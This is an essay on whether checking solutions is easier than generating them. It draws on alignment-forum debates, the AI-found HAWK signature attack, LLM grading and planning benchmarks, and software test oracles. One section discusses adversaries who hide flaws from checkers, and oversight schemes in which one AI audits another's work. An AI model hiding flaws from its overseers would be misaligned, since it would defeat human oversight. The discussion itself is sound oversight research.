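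The same goes for programs. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. A customer who wants a program that halts can reject this one without settling whether arithmetic is consistent. In effect, the customer uses a checker that rejects many good candidates, and relies on the generator to offer one that is easy to judge.

One commenter suggested a rule of this kind that accepts only programs that contain no loops and never call themselves. Every program that passes will halt, and the one-line program passes. But the rule rejects most useful software, since even a program that sorts lists of any length has to repeat steps. Sending candidates back works only if some candidate is both easy to check and good enough for the purpose.

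Engineers often arrange this in advance. Another commenter gave the example of websites that let visitors post text. HTML, the language of web pages, can carry harmful code that is hard to detect, so many sites accept only a simpler notation that can't express such code.

### Asking for a proof

Several commenters objected that Wentworth's generator offers no evidence. A program that counts to $10^{100}$ and then stops would take too long for anyone to confirm that it halts by running it. But its author can prove that it halts by pointing out that the counter goes up by one at each step and the limit never changes.

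One commenter gave the example of multiplying two prime numbers. The product of 53 and 59 is 3,127. Someone who receives only a product and wants to know whether it has exactly two prime factors has to look for them, and no known method is practical for a product of a thousand digits. If the person who multiplied the primes also supplies them, a computer can check them quickly, so the check was hard only because that person had withheld them.

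Another commenter pointed out that complexity theory compares finding an answer to a fixed yes-or-no question with checking it, and allows any evidence that can't support a false answer. Checking therefore never has to take longer than solving, because a checker can ignore the evidence and run a solver. Wentworth's example instead compares writing a program of the writer's choice with judging one that somebody else chose.

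That argument is correct, but it limits only the computation needed to run the checker. The checker it describes contains a complete solver, so writing that checker takes at least as much work as writing the solver.

### Many acceptable answers

The halting and sand examples both have a huge number of acceptable answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain why this matters in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They imagine a perfect generator, which returns a correct answer to any question, and a perfect checker, which gives the right verdict on any candidate answer, and ask when someone could use one to do the other's job.

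If a question has exactly one correct answer, one can check a candidate by comparing it with the generator's answer. Using a checker to find the answer takes much more computation, because one may have to run it on every possible candidate. If the answer is a string of twenty letters, for example, there are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ candidates.

With several correct answers, the comparison no longer works. Asked for an odd number, the generator might return 7, and comparing would then wrongly reject 9. Finding an answer gets easier at the same time. If S is the set of possible candidates and A the set of correct ones, someone who picks candidates at random and runs the checker on each will need on average

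$$\frac{|S|}{|A|}$$

tries. With 1,000 candidates, that is 1,000 tries if one is correct and ten if a hundred are. Chandak and colleagues compare this to throwing darts. A bigger board is easier to hit, but it can still be hard to say exactly where its edge runs.

One of their examples is producing two graphs that are not isomorphic. A generator can give one graph three edges and the other four. A checker must handle any pair, including non-isomorphic pairs that match on every simple count. Producing an odd number is also easy, since half of all whole numbers are odd, but checking one is easy too, because it only requires looking at the last digit. Having many acceptable answers therefore makes it easier to find one, while the difficulty of checking depends on how complicated the boundary between right and wrong answers is.

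### Adversaries and hidden flaws

Sending back doubtful candidates assumes that the customer can recognise them as doubtful. Wentworth worries mainly about an adversary who searches for a candidate that looks fine but isn't. Against an adversary, the checker has to be right about every input anyone might choose. His example was security, where writing a secure program is easier than establishing that somebody else's program is secure. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggested that this is because people who write something can stick to methods they understand, while people who check it have to cope with whatever methods the writer used.

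Christiano agreed that in security, an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that finding a flaw is itself a task that is easy to check. It may be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but it is usually easy to confirm a specific one that has been reported. People could therefore have one AI system look for flaws in another's work, then check the flaws it reports.

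He looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out. He then asked for a counterexample, a hole that remains hard to confirm even after someone has explained it.

Wentworth considered the lack of counterexamples weak evidence, because if such holes were common, people would miss most of them and struggle to confirm the ones they noticed. He also cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that jurors can fail to recognize when one lawyer has exposed a real error in the other's case. Christiano answered that some flaws are harder to confirm than others, so one can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, or that only an expert can confirm. With software, someone who can't convince anyone by explaining a flaw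 can also prove it exists by breaking into the program.

Another commenter was not reassured by a process in which an AI system reports a flaw, people fix it, and the system reports the next one. Each report may be easy to confirm, but the process never shows that no flaws are left. Pointing to one flaw can prove that a program is insecure, but there may be no comparably short proof that a program is secure.

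Some failures are also hard to trace afterwards. In Wentworth's example, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. When the product fails at launch, the worker who made a connector still doesn't know whether it caused the failure.

### HAWK and the cost of confirming a flaw

The signature scheme HAWK is a good test of Christiano's argument. A signature scheme lets someone sign a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. HAWK's public key describes a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, in a way that hides its simple structure. The secret key is in effect a way to recover that structure. Calling the scheme secure means claiming that no feasible method will recover a working key. Reviewers can't test every method, so their confidence grows with each attack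 that fails.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that can withstand quantum computers. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that someone who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could reduce the search for the key to a problem of half the size, but they left open whether such a symmetry could be found. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found one. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing charges. One copy of the model had dismissed the idea as infeasible before another made it work.

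Confirming the attack on HAWK was much easier than finding it. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's code takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server to recover a working key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target. The code then signs a message with the key and checks the signature with the reference software. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, calls this kind of result extremely easy to verify because anyone can run the code. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company's newsletter, reports that an outside cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours of its publication.

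The larger versions intended for real use are still too large to break in practice, so the claim about them depends on mathematics. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that the number of elementary operations needed to recover a key falls from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$ for HAWK-512, and from $2^{288}$ to $2^{182}$ for HAWK-1024. Anthropic describes this as halving the key strength. The lattice problem does shrink by half, but the exponents fall by only 28 and 37 percent.

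HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack. They had known about the attack since June, so the one-day gap doesn't show how long they took to check the mathematics. Doubling the parameters would have restored HAWK's security but made it uncompetitive.

Two years of expert review had not exposed the weakness, as Wentworth would expect, but once someone found it, others could confirm it in hours, as Christiano would expect. The reviewers had come close, though. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the HAWK designer Léo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks nearly succeeded, and van Gent says that his own work with Pulles was missing only one modest step. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

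Anthropic published a second attack on the same day, and it was much harder to confirm. It targets a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened to seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but nobody can carry it out because it requires the victim to encrypt about $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

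This partly meets Christiano's request for a counterexample, because confirming the attack took longer than finding it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers were not cryptographers and had to learn the subject as they went. The main difference from HAWK is that the researchers had no working break-in to look at, so they had to follow the reasoning.

Overseers would also have to deal with reports of flaws that don't exist. Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) posted an attack on HAWK in late June and conceded within ten days that they had made a counting error, and that their main algorithm appears to take more than polynomial time. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes a claim that would have affected far more than HAWK. Three other researchers refuted it that August by proving that the algorithm could not work.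 According to the blog Cryptography Engineering, AI models are better at producing results that merely look real than real ones. If an AI system reports a hundred flaws and five are real, people have to check all hundred, and the scheme Christiano proposes is practical only when each check takes little effort.

### Work done in advance

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* treats ease of checking as a matter of degree. Instagram took a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly check whether it works. For some data-processing programs, understanding someone else's code takes as long as writing your own. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay.

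The Instagram example holds for what a layperson can see. Someone who opens the site can tell that the photos load, but would not notice a security flaw that lets strangers read private messages. Judged on security, Instagram belongs at the other end of Wei's range, with the tasks that are hard to check.

An answer key prepared in advance can make a task easier to check, but it helps less when many answers are acceptable. Wei gives the example of naming a Dutch footballer, where a key helps only partly. A list of famous players settles many answers immediately, but someone still has to look up any player who isn't on it.

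Chandak and colleagues measured how much an answer key helps language models grade another model's answers. The answers were to hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and the grades were compared with those of a reliable rule-based program. On their measure of agreement, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the correct answers and 0.98 with them. A model about 400 times smaller scored 0.97 when it had the correct answers and only had to recognise whether two expressions meant the same thing.

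Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", according to which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- people agree on which solutions are good;
- checking one takes seconds;
- a computer can check many at the same time;
- the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions as better or worse.

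Wei's main evidence is that most of the tests researchers have proposed for AI are easy to check, and that AI has so far solved them. He also remarks that a test without the first four properties would be hard to popularize. His evidence therefore has the same weakness Wentworth found in arguments from NP, since researchers chose the tests partly because they were easy to check. It is good evidence that AI improves quickly where a reliable checker exists, but it doesn't show how many tasks have one. None of the five properties covers the work of writing the checker.

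### Language models as solvers and checkers

Researchers have also directly compared solving with checking by giving the same language models both jobs. *Hard2Verify* used 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote solutions in numbered steps. Human experts who had the official solutions then graded 1,860 steps in 200 of the models' solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient support or relied on an earlier mistake, and judged 58 percent of the steps correct.

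Even with an answer key, this took human graders more than 500 hours, or at least two and a half hours per solution, including several rounds of review. Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most about 15 minutes to write each solution.

The three models graded their own steps more accurately than they had solved them, but a model can do that by approving nearly everything. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, was among the 29 models that graded the full set. Its published scores imply that it accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps and caught only about 10 percent of the wrong ones. That still means it graded about 61 percent of all steps correctly, more than the 58 percent that were right.

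*Hard2Verify* therefore also reports the average of the share of correct steps a model accepted and the share of wrong steps it caught. A model that accepts everything scores 50 on this measure. Llama scored 54, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71 and GPT-5, the best, scored 87. The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve hard problems, which suggests that checking proofs takes a fair amount of the skill needed to solve the problems.

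Chandak and colleagues found a smaller gap between solving and checking. On MATH and on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, models were about as good at checking answers as at producing them, though the smaller models were worse at checking. In the checking test, a model saw each option for a question separately and passed only if it accepted the correct one and rejected all the others. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a model that judged each one correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 60 percent of the questions with ten. This all-or-nothing rule makes checking look harder than it does under the scoring in *Hard2Verify*, which counts each step separately.

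## How much of the solution a checker already contains

Results like these depend on which models the researchers tested and how they scored them. The critics' main argument for the strong thesis needs no experiments:

1. A faithful checker fixes exactly which candidates succeed.
2. Anything that fixes which candidates succeed contains an answer to the task.
3. Nobody can write down something that contains an answer without the knowledge needed to find one.
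4. Writing a faithful checker therefore takes the knowledge needed to solve the task.

The commenter who proposed scoring every refrigerator and buying the best reasoned this way. A checker contains an answer, in a sense that mathematicians can make exact, but people often write a checker without being able to find that answer.

### Turning a checker into a solution

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will print it.

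Let V be a checker that gives a verdict on every candidate and accepts at least one. This program prints an answer:

1. Reconstruct V from its shortest description.
2. Go through all possible candidates, from shortest to longest, and alphabetically within each length.
3. Run V on each one, print the first that it accepts, and stop.

Call the printed candidate x*. Reconstructing V takes K(V) bits of program. The other instructions are the same for every task, so they take a fixed number of bits, c. The shortest program that prints x* can't be longer than this one, which gives

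$$K(x^*) \le K(V) + c$$

A checker can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the first answer it accepts when candidates are tried in order. Suppose a safe opens only to one random sequence of 1,000 digits. Describing that sequence takes about 3,300 bits, and every faithful checker for the safe needs about as many, so writing the checker amounts to writing down the sequence.

The inequality also holds for partial checkers, but x* may then be wrong. For example, if a checker tests only whether a list is in ascending order, the first output it accepts is the empty list.

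### Containing an answer without having found it

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. For a sudoku with 25 printed digits, the program above might have to try about $3 \times 10^{53}$ ways to fill the empty squares. Whoever wrote the rules of sudoku did none of this work and didn't need to know a faster method.

Passwords are a more extreme case. A website can store a hash of a password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. To check a login, the site hashes what the visitor typed and compares the results. A thief who copies the stored hash has the whole checker but still has to guess the password. There are about $5 \times 10^{23}$ passwords of twelve printable characters, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 15 million years.

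The person who chose the password knew the answer, but someone writing a checker doesn't have to. To write a checker for red and blue colourings of the numbers up to 7,824, they only have to list the Pythagorean triples and have the checker test that none is all one colour. They can do this without knowing a valid colouring or how to find one.

In sudoku, the information that determines the answer comes from a general rule R and the details of the particular puzzle, p. The inequality becomes

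$$K(x^*) \le K(R) + K(p) + c$$

The author of the checker supplies only R, which serves every puzzle, and the newspaper supplies p.

Leonid Levin showed in 1973 how to turn any fast checker into a solver without knowing a method for the task. His universal search runs every possible program at once and checks whatever each one prints. A program of l bits gets a share of $2^{-l}$ of the computing time. If the fastest program for the job has length l and takes time t, including the time to check its output, the search finishes within about

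$$2^{l} \cdot t$$

as Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, states the bound. If a ten-bit program could solve the task in a second, the search would take about 17 minutes. For a 100-bit program it would take $4 \times 10^{22}$ years.

Theorists count the search as optimal because the factor $2^l$ depends on the length of the best program and not on the size of the problem. If P equals NP, the search already solves every satisfiable 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. Levin (2022) concedes in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that this notion of optimality ignores constant factors. He also describes a version of Kolmogorov complexity that counts time, in which doubling a program's running time adds as much complexity as lengthening the program by one bit. By that measure, an answer can be far more complex than its checker.

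Marcus Hutter points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that universal search is effective only with a fast checker. It can't directly search for a program that is right on every input, because there is no general way to recognise one. Hutter's algorithm instead searches for proofs that programs are correct. Its running time is within a factor of five of the fastest program with such a proof, apart from overheads far too large for practical use.

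### Plans and the models behind them

Unlike a sudoku, delivering a package to London doesn't come with every relevant detail written down. Checking a delivery plan before anyone carries it out requires a simulator that predicts where the truck and package will end up, and somebody has to write down the facts about roads and trucks that the simulator relies on. The critics' argument is strongest here, because these facts may be most of what a person needs to know to make the delivery.

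Classical planning, a branch of AI, studies tasks of this kind. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Planners usually read their tasks in a notation called PDDL. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains PDDL with a delivery example. A domain file lists the available actions, such as driving a truck between connected cities, along with each action's effects and the preconditions that must hold before it. A task file adds the particular trucks, packages, starting positions and goal.

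A plan validator is a simple simulator. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks that the plan is readable, that each action's preconditions hold in the current state, and that the goal holds at the end. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* proves that checking a sequence of state changes against a given planning domain takes polynomial time.

Finding a plan is much harder. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that it is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) notes that planners nevertheless work well in many domains. Planning is hard partly because a short task description may require an enormous plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 30 discs from one peg to another takes at least 1,073,741,823 moves. Even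 the validator would need a long time to check that plan, because checking time grows with the plan's length.

The gap between running a validator and running a planner says nothing about the domain file, which both programs need. Suppose block B is on top of block A, A is on the table, and the goal is for a robot to hold A. In the usual model, the robot can pick up a block from the table only if the three conditions below hold. Suppose the author of the domain file forgets the first one, and someone proposes the one-step plan "pick up A":

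| Precondition | True at the start? | Full model | Model with the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is on top of A | no | fails | not checked |
| A is on the table | yes | holds | holds |
| The robot's hand is empty | yes | holds | holds |
| Verdict on the plan | | reject | accept |

A real robot that followed this plan would lift A with B still on it, and B might fall. The correct plan is to lift B off, put it on the table, and then pick up A. A planner that uses the faulty file to find the shortest plan will return the bad one, because it has one step instead of three. The validator won't catch the mistake if it reads the same file.

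Leaving out an effect can cause the opposite error. If the file doesn't say that putting down a block leaves the hand empty, the validator will reject the correct plan at its last step.

### Who writes the model

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed using language models to generate plans and outside checkers to judge them. A model suggests a plan, a set of "critics" examines it, and a controller sends their objections back to the model for another attempt. Critics that enforce hard requirements, such as a plan validator, must all accept a plan before the system returns it. Other critics may judge style or personal preference, and these can be language models.

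At the time, only about 12 percent of the plans that GPT-4 wrote on its own would run without errors and reach the goal. With a validator and up to 15 rounds of feedback, the success rate rose to 82 percent on block tasks and 70 percent on delivery tasks. The rate was only about 10 percent when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects in the block tasks.

The claim in the paper's title is out of date. Corrêa and colleagues gave language models 360 planning tasks with their domain files and checked the plans with a validator. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best classical planner solved 234 with 30 minutes per task. Gemini still solved 231 when the researchers replaced all the names with random strings. This is progress in generating plans from a domain model that someone else has written.

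Kambhampati and colleagues recognised that their guarantees depend on the checker's model of the domain. They noted that a simulator can serve as the checker, but "someone has to write that simulator too!" In their proposal, human experts build the model once for each domain by correcting actions, preconditions and effects that a language model suggests. Users then help fill in missing details for each problem. In a travel-planning experiment, the language model also proposed a list of critics and wrote code for several of them.

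In *Text2World*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models write domain files themselves. They gave models plain-language descriptions of 101 domains, without the preconditions and effects, and scored the results on a scale that penalises both missing and superfluous items, with 100 for a perfect match. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 58 on preconditions and 59 on effects, rising to 65 and 67 after three chances to repair syntax errors. When the researchers examined one model's mistakes by hand, most were omitted preconditions or effects, like the one in the blocks example. They also asked a language model to find errors in the domain files, and its judgments agreed with human reviewers' only slightly more often than chance.

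*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated domain files allow the right plans. For each test problem, it took up to 100 plans from the true domain and counted how many the generated domain accepted, which penalizes a domain that is too strict. It then did the same in reverse, which penalizes one that is too permissive. Over 160 attempts, gpt-5-mini wrote a perfect-scoring domain 17 times without feedback and 35 times with the most successful kind of feedback. Even for the blocks domain, a textbook example, only 4 of 20 attempts without feedback scored perfectly. The feedback came from the true domain, so somebody had already written a correct model.

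More recent results are better but uneven. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), the best model's domain files led to applicable plans for 89.6 percent of the problems, while some weaker models rarely produced valid PDDL. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026), models repaired faulty domain files using examples of plans that should work and plans that should fail. The repairs with the best overall score satisfied 82 percent of these tests on average, but only 6 percent in one domain.

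Writing the goal seems much easier than writing the model. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked six language models to translate video-game testers' informal goals into PDDL. All six were right more than 92 percent of the time, and the best reached 96 percent. A formally valid translation can still state the wrong problem, so *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) adds a separate check that compares each generated problem with the original request, even if a planner has already solved the problem.

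The critics are right that much of the work of checking a plan is building the model. But checking is as hard as solving only if building the model is also most of the work of solving. In the Tower of Hanoi, a complete model takes a few lines, and the search is the hard part. In many everyday tasks, the model is the hard part. Once someone has listed which shops are open and what they sell, planning a shopping trip takes little further thought.

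### What a capable solver must know

A solver that is good at a wide enough range of goals can't avoid this burden by learning what to do without learning how the world works, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models*. "World model" has many meanings in AI (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). In this theorem it means an estimate of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s'.

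The theorem concerns agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent may fail sometimes, but its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. If it meets this standard, anyone who can observe which actions it chooses for different goals can work out each probability with an error of at most

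$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses goals that force a choice. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a sticky door opens when the agent pushes it. The agent must choose one of two goals, that the door will open at most 30 times in 100 pushes or that it will open more than 30. A competent agent chooses the more likely one. The observer can repeat the question with other numbers to find where the agent's choice changes, which reveals the probability that the door opens.

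If an event has a probability of one half, an agent that handles 101 subgoals as well as possible determines that probability to within 0.07. An agent half as successful determines it to within 0.1, or to within 0.01 if it can handle 10,001 subgoals. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound with 101 subgoals allows an error of about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. A very capable agent can therefore still have a poor estimate of how likely rare accidents are.

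The theorem assumes a finite environment with unchanging probabilities, in which the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if all its goals concern the result of its next action.

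This answers part of the critics' argument. If solving a wide range of tasks already requires a world model, needing one is not a special disadvantage of checking. The observer's method could even extract simulators from a general agent, but they would share the agent's mistakes and so would be poor at checking its plans.

For a single task, writing a faithful checker takes more knowledge than solving the task. A driver going from Paris to London needs to know the roads on only one route, while a faithful checker must also cover the roads on every other route someone might propose. The person writing the checker also has to put this knowledge into words, which the solver doesn't. Someone can be good at opening a sticky door without being able to describe how it will respond to a push.

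### Simulators written from rules

Games are the best evidence that a simulator can be much easier to write than a solution is to find. The rules of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to get four in a row, fit into a paragraph, and someone can learn them in a minute but still play badly for years. Yet the rules determine the best move in every position, so by the inequality above, a complete strategy is not much more complex than the rules.

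Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five games played with random moves. The model wrote a Python simulator that listed the legal moves, applied them and reported the result. The researchers tested the simulator against the recorded games and sent errors back to the model until the simulator passed every test or the model had made 500 attempts. A search program then chose each move by running 1,000 simulations of how the game might continue.

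On average, the model needed two calls to write a correct simulator for Connect Four, about five for a new variant of chess, and about 17 for backgammon. The simulator combined with search beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games.

Many of these wins are weak evidence of good play. All 200 backgammon wins and 189 of the 200 wins at the chess variant were forfeits, usually because Gemini tried an illegal move. Connect Four is better evidence, because the combination won all 200 games and only three were forfeits. The same model could write down the rules and still play badly, while search using those rules played well.

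Lehrach and colleagues also pitted a search using the written simulators against the same kind of search using each game's original code. The search using the backgammon simulator lost 92 to 93 percent of the games, although the simulator had correctly predicted more than 99.9 percent of the test moves. For the card game gin rummy, the model's code still predicted less than 80 percent of the test moves correctly after 500 calls, possibly because the game has a complicated, multi-stage scoring phase.

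In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) repeated the Connect Four experiment with newer models. The simulator and search won 29 games to 1 against the same model playing directly, and all the model calls in the study cost about $2. He then tested what happens when the simulator lacks a rule. He added a tie-break to a small board game, where it decided 2.5 percent of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A simulator without the tie-break could pass every test based on random games, but it won 40.4 percent of games against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5 percent for a simulator with the tie-break.

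The expected harm depends on how many games the test includes. If a missing rule costs a player a share L of games, and random play triggers it with probability q, then testing on N random games leaves an expected loss of

$$L \times (1-q)^N$$

Here L is 0.091 and q is 0.025. Twenty test games miss the rule 60 percent of the time, for an expected loss of about 0.055. A hundred games miss it 8 percent of the time. If the rule came up once in 10,000 random games, a hundred games would miss it 99 percent of the time. Competent players, especially search programs, may still steer towards positions where the rule matters.

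In these experiments, the language models turned stated rules into code but didn't work out the missing rule from examples, even ones Aguilar Martín chose to show it. The knowledge in the simulators came from the people who wrote the rules. As in sudoku, a game's written rules are the whole environment, but a delivery company has no official rulebook for how traffic behaves.

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), language-model agents had to discover the rules of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent wrote a simulator, checked that it reproduced everything observed so far, and used it to plan. As the agent carried out a plan, a program compared each new screen with the simulator's prediction and stopped at the first mismatch. With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of 25 games, compared with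 8 for GPT-5.4. The agent had to act in the real game to learn the rules, so building the simulator took many moves.

### Rewards as descriptions of tasks

The contrast between short rules and complicated play also appears in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. A reward function scores what happens, and a policy says what to do in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell observed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that the field assumes a reward function describes a task more briefly than a policy does and carries over better to new conditions. In chess, the reward function can be one point for checkmate, while a policy needs a move for every position. For a delivery, the reward function can be one point when the package reaches London, and it stays the same even if a road closes and the policy has to change.

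A reward function can only score a result that already exists, so checking a plan in advance also requires a model that predicts the result. This weakens the argument against the critics, which would be strong if the ease of writing a checker depended only on the reward function. Richens and colleagues describe how world models, goals and policies are related. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a world model, and their theorem finds the world model from a policy and its goals. The PDDL results fit this distinction between goals and world models, since language models translated goals far more reliably than they wrote models, though the studies used different tasks.

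A short reward function can also be hard to find. Ng and Russell studied how to infer one from an expert's behaviour partly because designers may have only a rough idea of what to reward. For an experienced driver, driving well can be easier than writing a checker for it. The driver weighs speed against safety and comfort on every trip, but may be unable to say how many minutes of delay a smoother ride is worth.

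## The test oracle problem in software testing

Software testers can automatically run a program on thousands of inputs and record every output, but they often lack a way to tell whether an output is right. They call this the oracle problem.

Suppose a program prints the ten-billionth decimal digit of π. If it prints 7, a tester cannot tell from the output alone whether that is correct. The tester can take a minute to write a check that rejects "12" or a blank line, because the output has to be a single digit, but that check would still accept any of the nine wrong digits.

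In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the right output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. She included programs that people write to find answers they don't have, programs that print more than anyone could check, and cases in which testers expect the wrong output because they misunderstand what the program should do.

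Weyuker thought such programs were still worth testing, since testers can often see that an output is wrong without knowing the right one. According to Howden, she suggested that the best approach may be to write a second program, possibly simpler and less efficient, and compare the results. This comes close to the critics' thesis, because the checker is then another solution to the same task. Much of the later work on testing is about finding methods that take less effort.

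### Where the verdict comes from

The 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues divides oracles into four groups according to where the knowledge behind the verdict comes from:

| Kind of oracle | Source of the verdict | Example for a sorting program |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | a specification of correct results | the output is in order and holds the same items as the input |
| Derived | other evidence, such as another program, an earlier version or other outputs | the output matches that of last year's version |
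| Implicit | knowledge that applies to almost any program | the program does not crash |
| Human | a person who looks at the output | a tester reads the list |

Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function, so it may give a verdict on some runs of a program and none on others. They compare it with an imaginary "ground truth" that is right about every run. Testers work with oracles that fall short of this, and they usually try to avoid having people judge the outputs. A person would need almost 28 hours to read 10,000 outputs at ten seconds each.

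### Treating every crash as a fault

A crash is nearly always a fault, whatever the program is for. In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from rules specific to one program. Safe memory use is universal, while the rule that each voter gets one vote applies only to voting software. A developer can write a check for a universal property once and use it on millions of programs, so writing it takes almost no work per program.

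Testers use crash checks mostly with fuzzing, in which a tool generates huge numbers of inputs, many malformed, and runs the program on each. Some memory errors don't stop a program, so testers often compile it with extra checks that stop it when such an error occurs.

Even such a simple rule can reject good work. Fuzzing usually reaches a library (code that other programs use) through a short program called a harness. FuzzingBrain's *Three Gates Before We File* explains that a harness can put a library into a state that no real caller would produce, and the library may then crash although nothing is wrong with it. FuzzingBrain therefore reports a crash to a library's maintainers only if it also happens outside the harness, for example in the library's own command-line tool.

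False acceptances are a bigger problem. A checker that looks only for crashes would accept a sorting program that always returns an empty list. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers faults of this kind, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work. These faults rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

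Fuzzing also tries only a tiny share of the possible inputs. There are about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ ten-byte inputs, and running them all at a billion a second would take about 38 million years. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem replaced this sampling with proof. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

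The proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). For each one, Claude proved that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check a programmer has put in the code). The guarantee holds in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it depends on the model's accuracy.

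OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, describes a method in which software automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and Claude wrote the proofs. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) gives that figure as the total length and notes that formal verification had been too expensive for almost everyone.

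Nearly all the effort here went into establishing trust. The specifications took little work because people had already written the fuzz tests, and "does not crash" can be specified without knowing what a library is for. A library with such a proof can therefore still give wrong results. For example, a compression library could lose half of every file unless an assertion in the fuzz test caught it. Ruling that out requires a specification of what the library should do. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows RFC 1950, a standard that people had written in 1996.

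### Relations between outputs

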